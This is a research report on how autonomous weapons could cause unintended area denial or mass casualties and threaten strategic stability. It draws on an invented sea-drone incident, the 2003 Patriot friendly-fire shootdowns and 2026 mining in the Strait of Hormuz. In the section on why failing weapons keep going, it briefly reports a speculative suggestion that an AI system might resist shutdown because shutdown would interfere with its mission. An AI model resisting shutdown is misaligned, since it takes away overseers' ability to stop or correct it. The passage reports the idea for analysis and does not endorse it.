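# Unintended area denial and mass lethality from autonomous weapons as risks to strategic stability

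## Strategic stability and the two kinds of failure

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. If it fails, it can make a stretch of sea, air or land too dangerous for anyone to use, or kill many people before anybody stops it, even though its owner intended neither. Either failure could push rival states in a confrontation closer to war. There is no confirmed case of an autonomous weapon's failure leading to a strategic crisis, so much of the evidence comes from older weapons, such as naval mines, and from wargames.

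This invented incident shows how both failures might look. Two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in dispute over a strait, and neither has fired yet. State A launches thirty armed sea drones to guard the approach to its naval base. Its officers set them to attack State B's fast patrol boats inside a box fifteen kilometres wide, for 48 hours. Jamming throws off the drones' satellite positioning, so they take up station in the commercial shipping lane instead, and the recall signal does not reach them. For a day they hit nothing, but captains can see them, and forty tankers stay in port. On the second night, a ferry from State B crosses the lane at speed. The recognition software misclassifies it as a patrol boat, and because every drone runs the same software, seven of them strike within a minute. The ferry sinks with 300 people on board, and State B's leaders know only that State A's weapons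 sank it.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition above is close to the one in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets American policy on these weapons. It depends on who picks the target. People write the criteria and launch the weapon, but nobody picks the particular ship or radar it hits. A weapon can meet this definition even if someone watches it and can call off an attack. The department calls such weapons "operator-supervised".

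An operator elsewhere controls a remotely piloted weapon, such as the American Reaper drone, and chooses its targets. A semi-autonomous weapon falls between remotely piloted and autonomous weapons. It may steer itself but should attack only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. The department defines a specific group fairly narrowly, so a particular flotilla of enemy vessels counts but a general class or model of target does not. State A's drones, which were instructed to attack any patrol boat of a certain kind, were therefore autonomous.

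A naval contact mine is much simpler. It explodes when a hull touches it, whoever owns the hull. Here it counts as an automatic weapon, meaning one that fires on a simple fixed trigger. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, used the word in much the same way, for threshold-based devices with predictable reflexes, and gave toasters and mines as examples. (Paul Scharre is an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.)

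The line between automatic and autonomous weapons is not sharp. A mine also kills without further human action, and Scharre pointed out that a machine's complexity has nothing to do with how closely people supervise it, so a very crude device can run entirely unsupervised. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) instead use "automatic" for the defensive guns and missiles that shoot down incoming fire within tight limits. The Department of Defense avoided the problem by leaving mines out of its directive. For this report, the important difference is that a mine does not select its targets. Mines are therefore poor evidence about software that mistakes a ferry for a warship, although they are good evidence about what happens to shipping when nobody can switch a weapon off.

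The Harpy, an Israeli munition, does select its own targets. It circles over a wide area, searches for radar signals, and dives into a radar it finds. Scharre compared it with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The HARM flies for about four and a half minutes, so its crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy can stay up for more than two and a half hours, so its crew needs only a rough idea of where radars might be. The Harpy dates from the early 1990s, which shows that a weapon can be autonomous without any of the recent advances in AI.

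Those advances do widen the range of targets. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), the V2U can operate where jamming has cut the radio link, and can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator. In 2021 a United Nations report said that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, had been used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous, but its manufacturer rejects that description.

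A weapon's autonomy depends on what its operators permit as well as on its engineering. Just Security gives the example of the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission alone, though the company says an operator still makes the final call on each attack. Altmann and Sauer noted that switching between operator approval and full autonomy might only require ticking a box on a screen, and that the weapon would look the same from outside. A rival who watches thirty drones leave harbour cannot tell which mode they are in.

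### What makes the failures unintended

Area denial means making a place too dangerous for others to use, whether or not anything there is hit. Militaries often do it on purpose, as with minefields. It is unintended when it covers a larger area, lasts longer or keeps out different users than the deploying state intended. In the invented incident, State A wanted to keep one kind of boat out of one small area for two days, but it closed a shipping lane used by other parties' tankers, with no end date.

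Outsiders have trouble applying this standard because it depends on what the deploying state intended. They can count the ships in port, but they cannot see what the officers at the naval base intended, and a state that closes a shipping lane deliberately has good reason to blame a malfunction.

The closest Scharre's report comes to this idea is in a footnote, which he credits to John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. Scharre wrote that an autonomous weapon that has stopped responding to commands could, much like a mad guard dog, cause serious trouble without attacking anything it should not. He called the possible result "accidental mining" and thought it could cover a much wider area than ordinary mining.

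Unintended mass lethality means many deaths from attacks that the deploying state did not mean to make. There is no agreed threshold for "many", and the nearest official term does not supply one. The Department of Defense defines an "unintended engagement" as any use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, so an attack on one wrongly chosen truck would qualify. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Civilian deaths that a commander foresaw and lawfully accepted in a planned strike do not count as unintended, however numerous they are.

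In Scharre's account, whether an error affects one truck or hundreds of people depends mainly on the damage a weapon can do before someone corrects it, multiplied by the number of weapons with the same flaw. Weapons that share software, data or sensors can all have the same fault at once, which is called correlated failure and is why seven drones hit the ferry instead of one.

All of this can happen even if the machine is not broken. The Department of Defense lists human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, alongside coding errors. Scharre went further and described a weapon on patrol at a tense moment that attacks a legitimate enemy target, as programmed, when no one meant to start shooting. If State A's drones had stayed in the correct area and sunk a real patrol boat that had drifted in with engine trouble, the software would have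 worked as designed, but State A might still have ended up at war.

### Strategic stability and escalation

In its narrow sense, "strategic stability" means that nuclear rivals have no incentive to strike first. The idea dates to the late 1950s and to writers such as the economist Thomas Schelling. If each side could absorb an attack and still retaliate (a second-strike capability), neither gains much by going first. In its broad sense, the term means that rivals are unlikely to slide into major war, nuclear or otherwise, though war remains possible under either definition. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) admits that the concept is clearer in the abstract than in particular cases. His working definition, that states see no need to start or escalate a war unless they do so deliberately, is close to the broad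 sense.

A closed lane and a sunken ferry immediately damage stability in the broad sense. They affect it in the narrow sense only if they also involve nuclear forces, for instance if the stray drones lie across the route State B's missile submarines take to the open ocean. Altmann and Sauer thought autonomous weapons would create new ways to put such submarines at risk. Horowitz is more doubtful, because small underwater vehicles have little power to spare and communicate poorly through water.

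Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns pressure to attack first during a confrontation. Altmann and Sauer took their definition from a 1985 report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Under that definition, a weapon is destabilising if, in a crisis, it adds significant incentives to launch a nuclear attack, especially "before there is much time to collect reliable information". They extended the definition to cover the step from peace to war as well as the step from conventional to nuclear weapons. They treated arms races, in which one side's deployments provoke the other's, as a separate dimension of instability.

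Unplanned escalation can be accidental or inadvertent. It is accidental when an event that nobody ordered sets it off, as the sinking of the ferry might. It is inadvertent when someone acts deliberately but does not foresee the effect on the other side. For example, State B might bomb the base that launched the drones without knowing that the base also houses part of State A's warning system against nuclear attack. State A's leaders could mistake the raid for the start of a nuclear war. *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), by the political scientist Barry Posen, examines this kind of danger in conventional operations that threaten an opponent's nuclear forces.

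An accident can easily lead to the inadvertent kind. Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that people's decisions cause wars, and that accidents can only prompt those decisions. On that view, the ferry matters less than what State B's leaders conclude from it. Some writers do not distinguish the two terms. Horowitz often uses "inadvertent war" for accidents too, and Altmann and Sauer write of "unwanted" escalation.

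Three bodies of international law are relevant to such an incident. The law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) governs how war is fought, including whom and what the parties may attack. The law on the use of force, which rests chiefly on the UN Charter, governs when a state may use force at all. The rules on state responsibility determine when a state is responsible for a breach of international law and must make reparation.

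### How the worry entered the literature

Scharre's February 2016 report dealt only with safety, setting aside law and ethics. He assumed that an autonomous weapon could at least sometimes do its job lawfully, for example undersea, where there are no civilians. He then asked how much worse a failure would be than with a similar weapon that needs a person's approval for each attack. The outcomes he feared included unintended escalation in a crisis, civilian deaths and friendly fire. He was writing about future weapons, and remarked that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist".

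That April, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer observed in a blog post, *Speed Kills* (2016), that few issues had caught the arms control community's attention so quickly. But in their 2017 article they found that the growing literature was mostly about technology, law and ethics, and that strategic stability had received little systematic attention. They mainly argued that militaries want autonomy for its speed, and that the human delay it would remove is also what gave Cold War officers time to recognise false alarms. They concluded that states should ban autonomous weapons in advance. Their evidence was necessarily indirect, drawn from the Cold War, remotely piloted drones, and civilian software such as the trading programs that played a part in the stock market crash of May 2010.

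Horowitz published an article on the same question in 2019. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, a summary of his talk on the subject, he examined two properties of autonomous weapons: greater operational speed and less human control over battlefield choices. It helps to distinguish them because they led to different failures in the invented incident. The shipping lane closed slowly, because nobody could recall the drones, while the ferry sank because seven attacks took less time than any officer would have needed to react.

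His 2026 article is more guarded. It is mainly about AI in nuclear forces, but it also covers how faster conventional warfare might put pressure on nuclear decisions. Horowitz gives the case for worry and then argues against it. Many of the alarming scenarios, he points out, require militaries to act against their own interests, since militaries want weapons that work and leaders dislike losing control over escalation. He also thinks people tend to trust a new technology too much at first, so the early years of adoption are the riskiest. He says there is no empirical evidence yet to decide between the two cases. He tentatively concludes that the more confident a state is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways.

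That is only partly reassuring about weapons like State A's sea drones. Horowitz says that trust matters far more for systems that can launch nuclear weapons than for ordinary ones, and a navy may well accept a risk from a cheap drone that it would never accept from a missile submarine.

Scharre's remark that autonomous weapons generally do not exist is now out of date, and American policy is changing. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomy in weapons; this report uses the American definitions of January 2023. On 2 December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported new guidance on setting up the command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

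## How autonomous weapons fail and why they keep going

State A's drones misclassified the ferry and, in a separate failure, could not be recalled. Better classification software would have saved the ferry but left the drones in the shipping lane, while a working recall signal would have cleared the lane even if the software was poor. Scharre makes a similar distinction when he defines control over an autonomous system. Operators must be able to predict what the system will do, including when it will fail, and to correct it when it does something they did not predict.

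### Why a weapon attacks the wrong thing

Engineers usually train recognition software on a collection of labelled examples, such as images of patrol boats, and then test it on examples held back from the same collection. A good score shows that the software can recognise similar examples, but it is much weaker evidence that it can recognise a boat half hidden by spray or one with a new coat of paint. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, add that conditions change during a war. If soldiers switch uniforms, for example, software trained on the old ones becomes less accurate, a problem engineers call data drift.

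Some of the errors are ones no person would make. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition networks labelled patterns resembling television static as animals, with more than 99.6% confidence. Letting a weapon fire only when its confidence score is high, an obvious safeguard, would therefore prevent it from firing in doubtful cases but not when the network is confidently wrong.

Public measurements of how well AI recognises targets in combat are scarce. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 studies published between 2013 and 2023. It concluded that AI was still worse than people at recognising objects in complex surroundings and struggled with tasks only slightly different from those it had been trained for. But most of those studies were reviews or position papers, and all predate today's models.

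A single accuracy figure can also mislead. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a drone that correctly identifies 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. In a district with ten armoured vehicles and fifty school buses, it would attack about ten vehicles and five buses. Trumbull's commander makes the drone less likely to kill children by sending it at night, when the buses are empty, and programming it to stay away from schools, though it remains just as likely to misidentify any bus it encounters.

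Sometimes a weapon recognises objects correctly but follows a bad rule for choosing targets. Colijn and Podar describe a hypothetical system that is told to reduce the sound of gunfire and starts attacking construction sites and firework displays. The Patriot air defence system had a real rule of this kind in 2003, which defined enemy missiles so broadly that a friendly aircraft could meet the definition. More training images would not fix this kind of error, because somebody has to notice that the rule is too broad and rewrite it.

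Other failures appear only when a system encounters something its designers did not test. Eight American F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line. The designers knew about the date line, but testing had not revealed its effect on the software. Rival weapons are harder to prepare for because neither side will show the other its code. Scharre's civilian example of competing systems interacting is the stock market crash of May 2010, when one program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and other firms' high-speed programs reacted to it. Regulators have since installed circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. Scharre pointed out in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) that battlefields have no equivalent.

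An enemy will also try to cause failures. It may break into a weapon's software, feed its sensors false signals, or study the weapon and exploit patterns in how it behaves. Scharre calls the last method "behavioral hacking". It is a difficult problem for designers because operators need a weapon to be predictable if they are to control it, but predictability also makes it easier to trick.

### Why nobody stops it

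People can stop a failing weapon only after they realise that it is failing, which can take a long time even for experts standing next to the machine. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators took eight minutes to discover that a cooling valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open. A repair tag was covering the first valve's indicator light, and the second valve's light had failed. An officer on shore watching thirty drones through a jammed radio link would have far less information than those operators had.

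If the link fails altogether, the weapon follows whatever instructions its designers gave it for that case. Scharre sorts these into three kinds:

| Setting | What the weapon may attack after losing contact |
|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Only targets that a person has already approved; it may not use lethal force to defend itself |
| Fail-dangerous | Approved targets, plus anything attacking it, within limits |
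| Fail-deadly | New targets that it finds for itself, as well as anything attacking it |

State A's drones were fail-deadly. A navy might sensibly choose that setting because an enemy could otherwise disarm the drones just by jamming them. Some navies might even cut the communications link deliberately to keep hackers out. Scharre thinks this would be a strange choice, since malicious code can still get in during maintenance and the owner could no longer recall the weapon. Even with the fail-safe setting, a drone that has stopped looking for targets but remains in a shipping lane may still keep tankers in port, because it looks the same from outside as an active one.

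Even where the link works, supervisors may not use it because they trust the machine too much, which psychologists call automation bias. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he recalls a general asking how to keep Patriot crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Cools and Maathuis note that people can also trust a system too little and keep overriding it when it is right.

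The last resort is a device that shuts the weapon down, either on command or automatically after a set time. Crews are usually on the same ship or base as today's supervised defensive weapons, so they can physically disable them. A drone far out at sea can only be switched off through its software, and Scharre warns that a single fault or hack could both cause wrongful attacks and block the command to stop. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. One example is the 2011 accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, which lost grid power after an earthquake and then lost 12 of its 13 backup generators to the tsunami that followed.

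Timers and other self-neutralising devices don't need a signal to work, but they can fail, as when naval mines drift while still live. The valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island was also an automatic safety device. More speculatively, Colijn and Podar suggest that an AI system might resist shutdown because it would interfere with the system's mission. They illustrate this with an invented scenario and do not cite a case involving a real weapon.

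### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of a highly automated weapon happened during the American-led invasion of Iraq, when Patriots shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computers classify whatever the radar detects and, as MIT Technology Review described in 2005, display the results as icons on the crew's screen. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

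The first was a British Tornado, hit late on 22 March as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's public account of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their screen showed an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radars) coming straight at them. The computer's criteria for such missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and the descending Tornado met those criteria. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

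A second check should have caught the mistake. Military aircraft carry an IFF ("identification friend or foe") device, which answers a coded radio challenge. The Tornado's did not answer, probably because its power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery could have tried a simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but the crew did not have the codes loaded. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. When the inquiry said the battery was operating "autonomously", it meant this isolation, not the machine's level of autonomy.

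The crew had about a minute to decide. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not concentrated on spotting false alarms. According to Scharre, the system was in semi-automatic mode, so a person approved the shot. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

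Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. In Hawley's account, this precaution helped cause the next death. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track on the screens. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

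US Central Command gave a different explanation. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), its investigators found that two batteries and a command centre had each mistaken the jet for a missile. Their reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered the launch. Scharre's version matches Hawley's but relies partly on correspondence with him, so it is not really independent support. However, Central Command's public summary did not explain how trained operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile, which a false track would help to explain. The accounts also differ on blame. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted, while Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who gave the order. In either version, involving more people did not give the pilot an independent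 check.

In another incident, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after its radar locked onto his aircraft. He destroyed the radar, but nobody died.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. Its full report is classified, but its public summary lists three shortcomings. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, batteries were badly connected to the rest of the air defence network, and Patriot's largely automatic operation did not suit the war. The system's designers had expected heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

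Ivor Caplin, then a junior British defence minister, told Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had several causes (Caplin, 2004). McCarthy (2013) reached a similar view in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* by studying how the parts of the system interacted. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system apparently broke, but the battery's computer applied its criteria as written and its crew followed their rules. The battery had no data link to headquarters, so it relied on encrypted IFF alone to recognise friendly aircraft.

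Hawley traces the trouble much further back, to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. It was adapted from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. His team's early studies found the mode unsuitable for use against aircraft, and the Army's first instructions were not to use it. After Patriot appeared to do well against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, the Army became complacent. Hawley warned developers about this in 1992 and "got nowhere". According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' skill at keeping track of everything else in the sky.

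These incidents are good evidence about why weapons attack the wrong thing and how little a human check may help in the last minute. They are much weaker evidence about weapons that keep going, because the Patriots stopped and people regained control after each shootdown. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot could have gone on to shoot down many more aircraft. This is plausible, since the conditions that led to the Tornado shootdown could easily have recurred, but it is still a thought experiment.

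### Are such accidents inevitable?

Scharre presents the shootdowns as "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways that nobody foresaw, and in a tightly coupled one, trouble spreads from part to part before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, which was both, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps, and several safety devices had activated within 13 seconds. Perrow argued that such accidents may be rare but that better engineering cannot eliminate them.

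The theory suggests that a human operator in a weapon system matters most because they slow it down. When each shot needs approval, one error does not automatically lead to the next. Removing the operator makes the system more tightly coupled, and an enemy adds surprises that never arise in a power station.

Other researchers point to "high-reliability organisations", which run dangerous technology for years with very few accidents. They credit this success to habits such as deferring to whoever knows most about a problem and studying near misses. They often cite American submarines. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. Forty years later, an admiral testified to Congress that the Navy had never lost a submarine certified under the programme. Some scholars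 have proposed the same approach for autonomous weapons.

Scharre doubts that it would transfer. The submarine service is small and specialised, whereas many countries and many kinds of unit could use autonomous weapons. Militaries have also had alarming lapses with nuclear weapons, which they have every reason to handle carefully. In 2007, an American bomber flew across the United States with six nuclear weapons that its crew did not know were on board.

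*Machine Failing* (2024) offers a third explanation, which is that failures can begin during a weapon's development. Contractors often write military software to a fixed specification, and the people who will use it try it only near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley recalled an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded it anyway, having already paid for it. The article's clearest example is from 1991, when a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's timing software became less accurate the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

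The 2003 shootdowns fit Perrow's theory less neatly than Scharre suggests. A false track combined with a misunderstood order is the kind of coincidence Perrow had in mind, but much of what killed the Tornado's crew was known beforehand. The encrypted IFF had done badly in many training exercises, Hawley had given his warning 11 years earlier, and Scharre accepts that the IFF failure and the operators' excessive trust were preventable. The high-reliability researchers could fairly say that a better organisation would have prevented that accident. But the US Army was not such an organisation, even though it had ample money and a psychologist telling it what was wrong.

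### What testing can and cannot rule out

Testing finds coding errors and measures how often a weapon fails in conditions the testers thought to include, but it rarely finds every error. Scharre cites a typical rate of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even those lower rates would leave between 2,000 and 10,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless. NASA did reduce the errors in the space shuttle's code to zero, but that code had only about 500,000 lines, and the task took teams of engineers a great deal of work.

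Rare failures are a problem even when the code is sound. If a weapon goes through 3,000 realistic and independent trials without one wrongful attack, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about one in a thousand, but not that it is as low as one in a million. In Iraq, there were millions of possible encounters between Patriots and friendly aircraft, so a failure too rare to show up in testing could still happen in the war.

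Those figures hold only if the trials resemble real use. The US Air Force's chief scientist concluded in 2015 that autonomous software has too many possible states for anyone to test them all. Testers also cannot reproduce an enemy's secret weapons or tricks that nobody has invented yet. *Machine Failing* cites research by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile defences need very different software settings in field tests and in war, so the version that passes the test may not be the one used in combat. Retesting after each software update or change in the battlefield would help with drift, but an army at war may not have time for it.

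Tests also don't prevent failures if nobody acts on the results. Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training before 2003. The Defense Science Board wrote that it was "puzzled" that the identification friend or foe (IFF) problem had never received enough support for a proper fix.

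## How a shipping lane can close without anyone intending it

State A's thirty drones closed a shipping lane for a day before they hit anything. The best real evidence about such closures comes from mines, especially those Iran began laying in the Strait of Hormuz in March 2026. Captains, shipowners and insurers face much the same decision with a mine as with a drone, because either weapon may be present and live, and nobody can switch it off.

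### From a few weapons to a closed lane

A state that lays mines or launches armed drones usually has limits in mind, such as an area, a period and a kind of target. It may want to keep landing craft off a beach as long as there is a threat of invasion, while its own ships use a gap that only their captains know about.

Those limits can fail in several ways. A storm can snap a moored mine's cable and set the mine adrift. A 1907 treaty requires such mines to become harmless once they break loose, but not all of them do. Crews working from small boats at night may not record where they dropped each mine. A contact mine will sink a neutral tanker as well as an enemy warship. A state that changes its mind cannot switch off an ordinary mine remotely, because the mine has no receiver.

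So far the danger may be small and local, but captains can't see where it ends, so once a ship has hit a mine, or a believable rumour puts one in the lane, they have to treat the whole lane as suspect. Iran had this effect before it had laid any mines that we know of. On 2 March, two days after the war began, a senior Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps officer announced that the Strait of Hormuz was closed and that ships entering it could be targets. Chihi writes in the Euronews article *Is Iran unable to locate its mines in the Strait of Hormuz?* that this statement alone disrupted shipping and sent oil prices soaring. The same day, according to S&P Global, its pricing service Platts stopped accepting crude for its Dubai benchmark if it had to pass through the strait.

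Shipowners then have to decide whether to sail. Suppose an owner estimates a 0.5% chance of losing a ship on one transit, and the ship and its cargo are worth $150 million. The expected loss is $750,000 per transit. If the ship carries 700,000 barrels of oil, that adds just over a dollar to the price of each barrel, which most buyers would pay. On these invented figures, the lane should stay open.

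It may not, partly because the 0.5% is a guess. If the true figure is 5%, the expected loss is $7.5 million, and in the first days after a strike nobody has enough data to tell which rate is right. An owner who waits a week can learn from other ships' passages at little cost, so every owner has a reason to let others go first. Crews also see the risk differently from companies. A company with many ships can treat a loss as a cost, but a sailor who makes fifty passages at 0.5% each has about a 22% chance of being aboard a ship when it is lost.

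Insurers price this uncertainty. Shipowners hold an annual war-risk policy and pay an additional premium whenever a ship enters a danger zone. *Barrel of oil now carries up to $8 in war risk insurance* (Urosevic, 2026) reported in September that this premium had risen for Hormuz from a fraction of 1% of the ship's value to as much as 10%. For a supertanker worth $140 million carrying two million barrels, 10% is $14 million, or $7 a barrel. That matches the estimate of $7 or $8 by David Osler, insurance editor of the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List, and is far above the $1 a barrel in the invented example.

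A few weapons can be enough to close a shipping lane. In *Three merchant ships struck as tensions rise in Hormuz strait* (RUSI, 2026), an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, doubted that Iran could physically close the strait with mines, since most minelaying vessels would be easy to strike. He still considered mining a threat because "it only takes a few to keep insurers nervous". Governments can reassure insurers by sharing the risk. By late June, according to *War-risk insurance braces for prolonged elevated premiums as Hormuz ceasefire buckles* (Recamara, 2026), the insurers Chubb, AIG and Berkshire Hathaway were backing a $40 billion American reinsurance facility.

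### Why clearing the lane takes so long

Suppose ten mines lie in a lane and a sweep has a 90% chance of finding each one. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.9^10, or only about 35%. On average, the sweep misses one mine. If a second sweep works equally well and its misses are independent of the first sweep's, the chance of having found all ten rises to about 90%.

The odds of finding every mine fall as the number of mines grows. With 80 mines, one such sweep would find them all about once in 4,600 attempts. Two sweeps would succeed 45% of the time, and three 92%. The real odds for repeated sweeps are lower, because a mine that escaped the first sweep by sinking into mud will probably escape the second as well.

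Lost records make it much harder to establish that a lane is clear. A team that knows the enemy laid ten mines and has found nine will keep looking for the tenth. Without a record, it cannot tell whether nine was all of them. A shipowner can accept an imperfect sweep, since one leftover mine in a wide lane may be a smaller risk than a winter storm. But someone has to vouch that the risk is that low, and insurers and crews have to believe it.

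Clearing mines also requires specialised ships, which navies tend to neglect in peacetime. The US Navy had recently retired the four wooden-hulled minesweepers it kept in Bahrain, and they arrived in Philadelphia for storage the same week reports of Iranian minelaying emerged.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

The strait runs between Iran and Oman. Before the war, about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas passed through it. About 138 ships crossed on an average day in 2025, normally keeping to marked lanes in the middle called the Traffic Separation Scheme. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

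By 10 March, American intelligence agencies believed that Iran had started laying mines, a few dozen at first. The Maritime Executive's *Iran Begins Laying Mines in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) said the news immediately raised the oil price by $10 a barrel. The US military reported destroying 16 minelayers that day, but small boats and midget submarines can lay mines too.

In April, the New York Times reported, citing American officials, that Iran could not find all the mines it had laid. The officials said Iranian forces had laid them haphazardly and might not have recorded every position, and that currents might have carried some away. According to Chihi's account of the report, neither side knew how many mines remained or where they were. Iran kept a narrow lane open, sometimes charging a fee for passage, and semi-official Iranian media published maps of routes thought to be safer. Iran's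 foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said the strait would reopen with "technical constraints" taken into account, which Chihi read as an indirect admission.

An interim peace deal in June made Iran responsible for removing the mines. On 26 June, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, estimated that about 80 lay in the old central lanes. By then, ships were using two replacement routes, one close to Oman that the United States coordinated and one close to Iran that Tehran controlled (gCaptain, *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes*, 2026). Six days earlier, shipping companies had been told that they could consider the Omani route at any time of day (Soon and Longley, *Ships Told They Can Use South Hormuz Route With Signals On*, 2026). But Pakistan, which coordinates navigational warnings in the area, reported a mine near Oman, on the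 side the US Navy had said was clear. Intertanko, the main trade group for tanker owners, told its members to wait.

The deal nearly collapsed in early July as the two sides resumed attacks. On 26 July, Iranian media reported that a tanker had hit a mine and exploded after leaving the route Iran had set. The Maritime Executive's *As Diplomacy Picks Up, Iran Claims Mine Strike on Ship* noted that the reports did not name the ship. The Jerusalem Post's *Oil tanker hits naval mine in Hormuz, explodes, Iranian media claims* found no immediate official statement from Iran, so the reports are weak evidence of a mine strike.

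On 25 August, President Trump announced that the US Navy had removed or detonated every mine in the strait's international waters. Three days later, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, made the narrower claim that the shipping lanes were clear. He said divers, Navy SEALs and aircraft had done the work over several months (Binnie, *CENTCOM commander says mines cleared from Hormuz shipping lanes*). Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, rejected Trump's claim and asked why, if it were true, no vessel was passing through. He added, in an interview reported by the Kurdish broadcaster Rudaw, that only Iran knew where the mines were.

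The dispute then moved to individual ships. In September, the Revolutionary Guards said that a tanker, the *El Gaia*, had struck a mine. Central Command replied that an Iranian missile had disabled the ship in August and an Iranian drone had hit it again that weekend (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Rejects Iran's Mine Claim as Hormuz Shipping Threat Remains Severe*). *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026) reported that by November the Guards were announcing mine strikes daily and naval experts doubted them. MarineLink's *Two Oil Tankers Hit Sea Mines in Hormuz, Iran Says* (2026) reported Iranian claims about five tankers at the start of December. gCaptain's *Iran's Revolutionary Guards Say Three Oil Tankers Hit Naval Mines* (2026) reported claims about three more on 4 December, which Reuters could not verify.

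Iran still seems to want to lay mines. On 29 November, an American aircraft destroyed an unmanned Iranian boat that, according to Central Command, was on its way to lay some. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Strike Reveals Iran Is Still Trying to Mine Strait of Hormuz*, pointed out that the incident did not prove that Iran had laid any new ones.

### How much traffic stopped

Counting ships has become difficult, because many now cross with their tracking transponders off. In mid-July, S&P Global counted 18 transits one day and 13 the next. Later figures come in two kinds, American counts of the ships that US forces helped through and independent tracking of the rest:

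| Period | US-assisted ships per day | Independently tracked ships per day | Source |
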